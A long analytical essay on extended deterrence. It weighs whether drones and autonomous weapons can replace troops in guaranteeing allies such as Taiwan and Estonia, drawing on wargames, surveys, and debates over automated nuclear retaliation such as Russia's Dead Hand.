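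A = s × G − (1 − s) × F

and the guarantor deters the attack when p, the probability that it intervenes, satisfies

p > A / (A + C).

If G = 10, F = 10 and a limited allied response would inflict a loss of 30 on the attacker, the threshold falls quickly as the invasion becomes less likely to succeed.

| Chance that the invasion succeeds if the guarantor stands aside (s) | Probability of intervention needed to deter (p) |
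|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% |

Suppose that replacing a brigade with drones lowered p from 30% to 10%. If the invasion still had a 75% chance of success, the swap would make an attack worthwhile. If the drones cut that chance to 60%, the attacker would do better not to attack, even though it would find the guarantor's promise much harder to believe.

Denial also helps reassure allies. In the earlier example, an ally that put the chance of an attack at one in ten needed p to exceed 50%. If its own drones halved its losses if abandoned, it would do better to rely on the guarantor at any p above zero. Halving is an optimistic assumption, because a country can be wrecked by an invasion it repels. But the example shows why the argument depends so much on the number of working drones.

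### Drones against an invasion fleet

The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but the Pentagon plans for a war there, and drone enthusiasts discuss Taiwan more than any other case. To invade, China would have to carry an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Its ships would be exposed for hours, and a defender with enough cheap weapons might sink many of them before they reached shore.

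*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a cautious assessment of this idea. Its researchers assembled data on military drone transfers since 1995, studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and ran a tabletop exercise on an invasion of Taiwan. They concluded that China was better placed to use drones in such a war than the United States or Taiwan. China already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap drones. American forces would have to operate across much greater distances, so they would need drones with more range and endurance, which cost more than those made famous by the war in Ukraine.

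CNAS judges that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan. It says they worked best in earlier conflicts when they found targets for artillery or missiles, and that they could help Taiwan in the same way. It cites a 2020 RAND study, which concluded that hundreds of cheap, networked drones could guide long-range American missiles towards the invasion fleet. CNAS also recommends affordable one-way attack drones with fairly simple autonomy to overwhelm the fleet's air defences, and explosive drone boats like those Ukraine used with anti-ship missiles to deny Russia control of parts of the Black Sea.

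The shortest-range drones would have to be on Taiwan before a war began. Shipping them in afterwards would occupy scarce transport aircraft and ships and expose the crews to attack. CNAS therefore suggests that the United States consider storing drones there in peacetime, while weighing the military benefit against the political risk. China might treat the shipments as a provocation, or as a reason to act before more arrived.

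*Asymmetry Rising*, published by the maritime security organisation CIMSEC, describes two uncrewed boats that Taiwan is developing for mass production, the Endeavour Manta and the Kuai Chi. They can scout or carry explosives into a warship. Weapons like these don't depend on an American decision to fight, so they reduce s whatever happens to p.

Underwater drones look less promising in the Taiwan Strait itself. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) found that long-range models could be useful for surveillance before a war, dealing with mines and swarming attacks at chokepoints, but that the strait's shallow, confined waters left them vulnerable. They would help defend Taiwan but not decide the outcome, and they would help only if the United States and its allies deployed many of them and planned well ahead. Compared with crewed submarines, the Atlantic Council considers the drones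 cheap, expendable and harder to trace to their owner, but slower, less versatile and easier to destroy. Being hard to trace is useful for spying, but it doesn't help a guarantor show an adversary its commitment.

None of these studies estimates s, and any estimate would be hard to trust because China would adapt during the war, as Russia did in Ukraine. CNAS treats Ukraine as a cautionary tale because Ukrainian engineers kept inventing new ways to use drones, but Russia copied them and then produced drones on a scale that Ukraine could not match.

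### The trouble with producing thousands

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to give American forces several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years, with China in mind. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that most of these were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

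Steckler, a former Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, blames obstacles at every stage between the laboratory and the front line. Committees from the separate armed services chose Replicator's aircraft, and two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its warhead. American law restricts Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". Commanders may also distrust what they receive. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

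In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. The cuts may get drones to units sooner, but Steckler attributes the Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine partly to limited testing against electronic jamming. A drone that fails the first time an enemy jams it does not contribute to deterrence by denial, and an adversary may discover the weakness before the drone's owner does.

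Uncrewed weapons are also less autonomous than the term "killer robots" suggests. Steckler writes that all the uncrewed systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Small drones can't carry the computers and sensors that the best software needs. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomy systems for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". Larger aircraft are less constrained, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for drones that fly alongside fighter jets.

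Modest autonomy can still make a large difference. Ukrainian firms sell guidance modules for about $300 that keep a drone on course towards a target its pilot has chosen, even after jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler cites a finding from the think tank CSIS that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need to launch about 13 to 15 drones to get ten to a target, instead of 50 to 100. For Taiwan, that would mean far fewer drones to build and ship before a war, although Steckler notes that the precision of such strikes remains low.

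The war with Iran offers a more encouraging example. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to make LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. It is still unclear how many the company can produce.

Steckler expects a major war with China to remove many of the obstacles, as the Second World War did for American industry. That would help the United States fight, but it would come too late to deter. An adversary deciding whether to invade will count the drones that exist and the factories that can already make more. Replicator's disappointing result may therefore have somewhat weakened deterrence, since the Pentagon had publicly announced its target number and date.

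### The Baltic states and the problem of being seen

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania border Russia or its ally Belarus, so NATO would not have to carry drones across an ocean to defend them. The short-range drones that work in Ukraine should work there too. CNAS found that small drones in Ukraine had made it difficult to gather forces for an attack, which helps a weak defender.

Russia also has these drones, and they favour the side holding ground. If Russian troops seized an Estonian border town overnight, NATO would have to attack to recover it, under the same kind of drone swarms that have caused attackers such heavy losses in Ukraine. Cheap drones therefore protect an ally best if they are ready at the border on the first day, because a week later the enemy may already have dug in behind its own drones.

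*Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that NATO's forward forces in the Baltic states strengthen the alliance's political credibility, but that surveillance by drones and satellites has also made them easier to find and destroy. Their visibility may encourage Russia to strike them first and then present NATO with a quick, completed conquest. Clingendael recommends combining dispersed forces that are hard to detect with a credible forward presence.

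The two halves of that recommendation are in tension. A hidden drone unit may survive the first hour of a war and stop a column of tanks, but Estonian voters can't see it on parade, and Russian planners may not know it is there. A battalion reassures people because everyone knows where its barracks are, but that also makes it a target. NATO would have to let Russia learn enough about its hidden forces to fear them, without revealing where they are.

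### How much is a tripwire worth?

Tripwire theory holds that the deaths of soldiers stationed with an ally would bring the guarantor into a war. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Rethinking Reassurance*, recall Thomas Schelling's description of tripwire troops, who would die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". If the theory is wrong, replacing those soldiers with machines would do little to weaken the guarantee.

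In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute the theory. They argue that small deployments do not deter, and that a state should send troops only if the troops can shift the local balance of power on their own. A force that the attacker can overrun in a day leaves s almost unchanged, so all its value has to come through p.

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested tripwire theory in two survey experiments on the American public. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) identifies two reasons why the deaths of forward-deployed troops might lead Americans to demand escalation: a wish to protect the country's reputation and a wish for revenge. The Cato Institute, which has long favoured fewer American deployments abroad, describes the results as undermining the logic of tripwires.

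The surveys suggest that a tripwire's effect on p is smaller than Cold War strategists assumed, so an ally that agreed to exchange 500 American soldiers for 5,000 good drones might give up less than it feared. The surveys are not conclusive, however, because a president decides whether to fight, with advice from officers who may feel the loss of troops more keenly than the public does.

### A war game with thinking machines

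The most direct test of how machines affect deterrence between major powers is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States and American allies including Japan, in a future where all had many AI and autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the players' moves.

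The game began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for advising commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend much on Laoshi.

Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy, so the ships could fire on incoming missiles without waiting for a person. China watched the exercise but took no action.

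China next followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this and could not tell what China meant by it, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft. Nobody had yet died when the American and Japanese players decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. Missile defences stopped some of the attack, but the fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory, and the game ended. The American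 players said that they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND drew four insights from the players:

- Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.
- Allies and adversaries may not see the replacement of crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment.
- Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve.
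- The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

The first two seem to conflict. If a crewed ship deters better because people are aboard, removing them should look like a retreat. The two can be reconciled if commitment involves more than risking lives. A guarantor that replaces 20 old aircraft with 200 capable drones has spent money and stayed in the region, and an ally may care more about that than about whether the aircraft have pilots. An adversary weighing the consequences of destroying the drones has more reason to care that no one is aboard. But these impressions come from one game, and other players might have formed different ones.

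Using autonomy settings as a signal resembles an old idea in deterrence theory, that a threat becomes more believable when the state making it gives up the power to hold back. Automated nuclear retaliation would be the extreme case. However, a setting in a ship's software is a poor signal unless the other side can observe it. China could see the ships around the Senkakus, but in a real crisis it would have only its opponents' word that the missile defences were on automatic. The setting was also purely defensive and did not commit anyone to punishing an attack on Japan.

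RAND also compared forces by whether people or machines made most of the decisions, and whether people or machines were mostly the ones at risk. It judged escalation least likely, and mistakes least harmful, when people made the decisions and machines took the risks, because the decision-makers had time to think and less reason to retaliate over the loss of a machine. It judged the reverse most dangerous, with machines making quick decisions and people dying as a result. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, and China, which had left many decisions to AI while keeping crews on its vessels, was closer to the dangerous one.

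The United States and Japan lost. According to the Sasakawa account, their approach was less escalatory but left them passive, while China chose when to raise the stakes. This is awkward for a guarantor, because the arrangement that best keeps a crisis under control does so partly by making losses easier to tolerate, and an adversary that expects this has less to fear from inflicting them.

The comparison also doesn't explain every move. The first deaths followed a decision by people on the side that had put machines in the line of fire. China may have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft was fairly safe, and for two moves it was. Its opponents had a limit, but nobody seems to have known where it was until China crossed it. Soldiers make such a limit easier to see, because any attacker understands that killing them is serious.

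### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used wargames to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard an aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. In the fictional scenario, the state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over neighbouring Dakastan, a US ally. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

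Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical. None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes on Katunia, while all three MC-12 teams did.

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof, but the split would be unusual as a coincidence. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever had been shot down, the chance that those three all landed in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven.

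The discussions help explain the result. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off". Still, most of the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and their plans included diplomatic protests, a show of force, fighter escorts for later drone flights and a threat to strike if Katunia did it again.

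Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued. So having a person aboard seems to matter even when no one dies.

Governments have behaved similarly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump remarked, "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States answered with a cyber attack.

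These results are encouraging for keeping crises small but more worrying for extended deterrence, because Katunia attacked American equipment that was helping to protect an ally and faced no military strike in response. Lin-Greenberg reports that a further wargame showed leaders are more willing to shoot drones down when they expect little retaliation. If an adversary can destroy the guarantor's drones one by one at little risk, it can wear down the ally's defences without giving the guarantor enough reason to fight.

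However, Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring a stronger response, particularly from a state with few drones to spare, and something like this happened in the RAND game. This makes the two results easier to reconcile. Lin-Greenberg's teams were responding to the loss of one drone in a remote border dispute, while RAND's players had seen China attack a major ally's trade and then shoot down the aircraft sent to protect it.

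Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), extends the argument to crises more generally. It adds that drones can provide intelligence that averts a serious clash, and that a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. According to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), the book also warns of moral hazard, because leaders who think force carries little risk may use it more often. Russia's flights into NATO airspace in 2025 fit the book's argument about crises. NATO members typically tried to shoot down the drones, but when three crewed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, allied aircraft intercepted them without firing.

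### Which forces allies and foreign officers believe in

The wargame researchers did not ask people in the protected countries what would make them feel safe. In a 2018 essay, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argued that drones and ship-based air defences might reassure NATO's eastern members better than a token force of soldiers. They reasoned that a president who dislikes alliances might withdraw vulnerable troops when a crisis began, or fail to respond if they were killed. Because drones would put few Americans in danger, allies could expect the United States to keep them in place and use them. Former senior officials from the Baltic states told them that they valued American "skin in the game" but also wanted weapons that could counter Russian air power. A former Estonian defence official said that advanced weapons improved "the effectiveness of tripwire forces", which suggests adding such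 weapons to soldiers rather than replacing soldiers with them.

The two scholars then studied the question more systematically in an article called "Trivial Tripwires?". They treated reassurance as a product of two things, the guarantor's resolve and its capability, and compared four ways of providing it:

- tripwire forces, which show resolve but can't do much fighting
- fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment, which offer both resolve and capability
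- offshore forces, which are capable but easier to withdraw
- transient demonstrations, such as a bomber flight, which offer less of either

The evidence came largely from surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe, who felt safest with forces that could fight. This supports the view that allies care about military capability as well as about American lives being at risk. It gives less support to replacing soldiers with drones, because the experts found a large number of combat-capable soldiers most reassuring. Even the 2018 essay had called a permanent American base the "gold standard".

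Oriana Skylar Mastro, a Stanford political scientist who studies China's military, doubts that the findings apply in Asia. In *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, she argues that a force serves as a tripwire because of the danger it faces, not its size. A force's capability also depends on the enemy, so a deployment that would reassure Lithuania might look weak against China's missile forces. And a brief naval operation near China can be dangerous enough to show resolve. By this reasoning, a few dozen American technicians running drones on an island within range of Chinese missiles could be a stronger tripwire than a brigade in a safer place.

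The American scholar Amy Zegart has challenged the assumption that a signal has to be costly to be believed. On that assumption, risking soldiers proves determination because only a determined state would do it, while sending a drone proves nothing. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they gave costly signals less weight than theorists had assumed, and that drones could show resolve in other ways. One way is by allowing a state to fight for longer. If a president values an ally at 5 units, and a war fought by soldiers costs the United States 1 unit a month, the adversary can hope that the Americans will give up after five months. If drones reduce the cost to 0.1 units a month, the Americans could continue for 50 months, and the adversary may decide that it can't outlast them.

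Endurance is most useful in a long war against an opponent that can't strike back effectively. Zegart was thinking mainly of states with armed drones threatening states without them, and she expected future drones to survive in defended airspace. Russia and China, however, have many drones and strong air defences. A quick seizure of Taiwan or a Baltic town would also test whether the guarantor would enter the war at all, and low monthly costs make entering easier but do not guarantee it.

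| Study | Participants | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND wargame | Players representing China, the United States and its allies | Autonomous and other uncrewed systems | Crewed systems may deter better, but replacing them may not look like a weaker commitment |
| Lin-Greenberg, wargames | 28 people with military experience, in seven teams | Remotely piloted aircraft | Strikes recommended by 0 of 4 teams after losing a drone and 3 of 3 after losing a crew |
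| Lin-Greenberg, survey | 158 American officers | Remotely piloted aircraft | Milder responses to the loss of a drone |
| "Trivial Tripwires?" | Defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe | Types of military deployment, not autonomy | Fighting forces reassure most |
| Zegart | 259 foreign officers | Armed drones under remote control | Costly signals less credible than theorists assumed |

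Only the RAND game tested autonomous systems, so the best controlled evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. Autonomy could change the results in either direction. An adversary might treat an autonomous drone's attack as a malfunction and not respond, or it might fear a machine that no one can call back. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that the effects of greater drone autonomy are still an open question.

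The studies disagree most clearly about costly signals. American deaths led Lin-Greenberg's teams to recommend force, as tripwire theory predicts. Zegart's officers doubted that risking lives is such a strong signal, and Musgrave and Ward's surveys cast doubt on the public anger that is supposed to follow the deaths. The studies may disagree partly because they put people in different positions. A planner who has just lost four colleagues may want to retaliate, while a foreign officer judging American resolve from outside may not expect retaliation. Deterrence depends on the outsider's expectation, because p is the adversary's belief.

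### Who would be at the controls?

The choice between soldiers and drones is also less sharp in practice than in the experiments. Many drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable to a nearby pilot, because no one can jam a cable. Even drones with better autonomy need people to launch, repair and rearm them. Short-range drones defending Taiwan or Estonia would need crews within reach of the enemy's weapons.

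If those crews were American, the guarantor would have a tripwire that could also fight, which is close to what the experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe said they wanted. If the crews were Taiwanese or Estonian, the drones could still make an invasion fail, but destroying them would kill no Americans. Greater autonomy would reduce the number of people needed at the front, and with it the risk to American lives that ties the guarantor to the ally. Washington could use more autonomous weapons and still preserve that risk by keeping some of its own soldiers beside the machines, even after they were no longer needed to operate them.

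## Could automated nuclear threats frighten a guarantor into abandoning an ally?

An adversary can also weaken a guarantor's promise by threatening the guarantor. If Russia invaded Estonia, it could warn that it would launch a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helped Estonia. In the president's calculation, with V = 5 and D = 100, Russia would only have to persuade the president that r, the chance that fighting leads to a nuclear exchange, was above 5%.

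But Russia would face the same problem that guarantors do. A Russian leader who fired a nuclear weapon because NATO aircraft had bombed Russian troops in Estonia would risk Moscow for Tallinn. A president who expected that leader to hold back could put r well below 5%. To make the threat more believable, the Russian leader might hand the decision to a computer and tell NATO about it.

### Brinkmanship and tying hands

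Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of a war that neither side wants, hoping the opponent will give way first. Thomas Schelling called it a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state that uses it doesn't have to convince anyone that it would choose nuclear war, only that the crisis might end in one. It is often compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

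Political scientists use the term "tying hands" for moves such as making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon, putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that all of these still leave the decision to fire to a person, who may refuse. A computer would not refuse unless its programmers had given it a reason to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

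People would still have to build an automated system and switch it on, and they might keep a way to switch it off. The only well-known precedent, the Soviet system Dead Hand, left more decisions to people than is commonly believed.

### What Dead Hand does

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes how they prepared for this:

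1. When early-warning systems detected an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order later.
2. Protected command posts would then wait for the launch order itself.
3. If a post lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, its officers could issue the order themselves.
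4. Special missiles would fly over the country broadcasting the order, and surviving missiles in silos would launch without any action by their crews.

Many writers use Perimeter as another name for Dead Hand, but strictly speaking it is only the system of broadcasting missiles used in the last step. That step was automatic, but officers in a bunker made the decision before it.

Some Soviet officials wanted to go further. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' Dr. Strangelove meets reality (2006)* quotes a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Leaders would have activated it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The notification would have made the system a way of tying hands, because a threat can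 frighten an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. There is no evidence that the Soviet Union ever used its actual system, Dead Hand, this way, and it kept that system secret. Dead Hand's main value was to Soviet leaders, who had less need to fire at the first warning if they could count on retaliation after their deaths.

The United States had a similar arrangement that relied less on machines. Blair (1993) wrote that American commanders had traditionally held authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

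Dead Hand returned to the news in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that Russia greatly upgraded one of the system's bunkers inside a mountain in the Urals between 2018 and 2024. Podvig accepts the evidence of an upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, explains that an officer makes the final decision only in the automated mode.

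According to Podvig, the automatic mode was already possible in the 1980s, and it differs little from the other mode, since an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little judgment. This is a reasonable view of Dead Hand, because the officer would be deciding after nuclear weapons had already fallen on Russia. It would not apply to a threat over Estonia, where the machine would be the first to use nuclear weapons and a person in its place would have strong reason to hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, draw a similar distinction between Dead Hand, which they call fundamentally defensive, and automation used to protect a conquest.

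### Three experiments about Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with a story set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

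In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

Study 1 randomly assigned 800 British citizens to read one of the two versions. Its automated version included a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Study 2 removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin in the other version, because a real system might include an override. Study 3 used Study 2's wording with 117 members of the British Parliament (MPs). Because this group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

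| Study | Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes | Willingness to intervene | Chance that Russia uses them by mistake if NATO stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher under automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed intervening, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| 2: about 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
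| 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The two public studies support the claim that people find an automated threat more believable. The evidence that it makes them back down is weaker, because that effect was no longer significant with softer wording. Even in Study 1, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported using missiles or strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's obligation to defend Estonia and to some respondents' belief that Putin was bluffing.

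They also expected automation to work against Russia by making the British public more alarmed, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Study 1 found no significant change in any of these. Nuclear threats alarmed people so much, with or without automation, that there was little room for an increase.

The results on accidents complicate the argument. If staying out carries its own chance e of a nuclear launch, the extra risk from fighting is only r − e, and fighting makes sense when

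(r − e) × D < V.

In Study 1, automation raised the perceived r by about 12 points and e by about 13, so r − e hardly changed. By this calculation, staying out of the war gave no more protection from an automated system than it did from Putin. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would turn the system off once NATO backed down, which would make backing down safer than the calculation implies. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself push a target to back down, but this makes sense only if backing down ends the danger.

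### Why did the MPs back down?

The MPs' responses matter more than the public's because MPs are closer to the people who would decide. The MPs were less willing to intervene when the threat was automated, but they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. An MP who thinks the chance is 39% but could be anywhere from 10% to 68% may be more cautious than one who feels sure of 39%. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the extra caution would have to come from a dislike of uncertainty itself or a determination to avoid the worst outcome, however unlikely. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this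 to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is safer because the possible penalty for being wrong is infinite.

The other explanation is that automation gives leaders a political excuse. An MP might find it easier to justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to one more threat from Putin. The excuse could work even if nobody's estimate of r changed.

The result may also be partly chance. A 9-point difference among 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. The reported probability of a result like this arising by luck is about 2%, but the study compared answers to three questions. If those questions were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 6%. Reading both versions might also have encouraged MPs to give different answers to each, though MPs trying to please the researchers would presumably have raised their estimate of nuclear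 use as well.

An MP who believed the 39% figure and still supported intervening would, by the president's calculation, have to value defending Estonia at more than 39% of the damage from nuclear use. Some MPs may have imagined a single small weapon used on a military base, which would do much less damage than an all-out war. The story also concerned a threat to Britain and its neighbours. An American president, whose cities Putin had not named, might respond differently, and the American response would matter most to Estonia.

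### Would anyone believe the machine was on?

In the experiments, intelligence agencies removed a doubt that would dominate a real crisis. Suppose that a president puts the chance of nuclear use at 1% if Putin decides and 50% if a machine does, and puts the chance that the machine is really in control at a. Then

r = a × 50% + (1 − a) × 1%

and r passes the 5% threshold when a is about 8%. A leader would not need to prove that the system was on, only to make it a serious possibility. Schwartz and Horowitz are therefore right that an uncertain claim could still have some effect.

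However, Putin's best option would be to announce an automatic system and secretly keep an off switch. This would bring most of the leverage with much less danger, and NATO would know that. If the president assumed that Putin could and would stop the system, the 50% would fall back towards 1% and the announcement would add almost nothing. No one outside Russia could confirm that the software lacked an override. A public test might prove that the system could fire on its own, but not that nobody could stop it.

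Russia would also have to activate the system, and convince NATO that it had, before NATO responded. If NATO aircraft were already attacking Russian troops when Russia switched it on, the system would launch at once. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so British soldiers might be fighting within hours. Stationing troops there in effect commits NATO to fight, though less firmly than an automated system would.

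The rule would leave gaps. A system that reacts to missiles and strike aircraft might not react to artillery or reinforcements arriving by road. Russia could widen the rule, but adding triggers would make the system more likely to start an accidental nuclear war, which could destroy Russia too.

For these reasons, Russia's existing nuclear threats are probably a greater danger to the guarantee than an automated one would be. Still, Russia is the only major nuclear power in this contest that has not publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear use. A leader who was losing a war and had few other ways to keep NATO out might accept risks that look foolish in peacetime.

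### Could a guarantor automate its own promise?

In principle, a guarantor could use the same method. If a computer were set to respond to an invasion of Estonia with nuclear weapons, the answer to de Gaulle's question about trading New York for Paris would no longer depend on a president's nerve. The adversary's estimate of p could approach 100%, which would be high enough to reassure even the anxious Europeans Healey described.

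No one has made a prominent proposal of this kind. The best-known case for an American Dead Hand, by the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, concerns attacks on the United States. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* sets out their original 2019 argument that the time available to respond to an attack has shrunk. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six. Lowther and McGiffin considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence of an attack, or putting the adversary under similar time pressure to push it towards arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in all three and suggested an automated response as a fourth option, while conceding that AI has many failures.

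*The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) acknowledged that the reaction was mostly critical. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gave a more detailed version of the proposal. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and order the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

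The proposal could help an ally indirectly. If Russia were certain that any strike on America would bring retaliation, it might be less willing to escalate a war over Estonia, and the president's r would fall. But Russia already has good reason to expect retaliation for an attack on American cities. The harder question is whether the president would enter the war at all, which a faster reply to an attack on the United States does not settle.

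A country can also guarantee retaliation without responding quickly. American missile submarines, for example, can survive a first strike and fire later. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, argued for a delayed response option in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Dead Hand served a similar purpose by letting Soviet leaders wait. Lowther and McGiffin recognise this purpose, but their automatic mode would let a computer order a response before the first warhead had landed.

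They propose to prevent errors by having several different algorithms assess the same data, with people stepping in if the algorithms disagreed. If three algorithms each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion cases. But their errors might well be linked, because engineers have no data from a real nuclear war and would have to test all three on similar simulations. People have caught such errors before. Podvig recounts that when the Soviet missile force once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error.

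Extending an automated nuclear threat to protect an ally would make the problem worse. A missile launch produces heat and a radar track, but an invasion might begin with soldiers without insignia or a staged border incident. Someone has to judge whether such an event is an attack, and how serious it is. A skirmish could start a nuclear war if the programmers set a low threshold, but Russia could keep its aggression just below a high one.

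The machine would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose automation cut the yearly chance of an attack on the ally from 2% to zero. If the president values the ally at 5, the expected benefit is 2% × 5 = 0.1 a year. If a mistaken launch led to a nuclear war, with a loss of 100 on the same scale, automation would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a launch stayed below 0.1% a year, or about one in 1,000 years. No one could establish such a low rate by testing.

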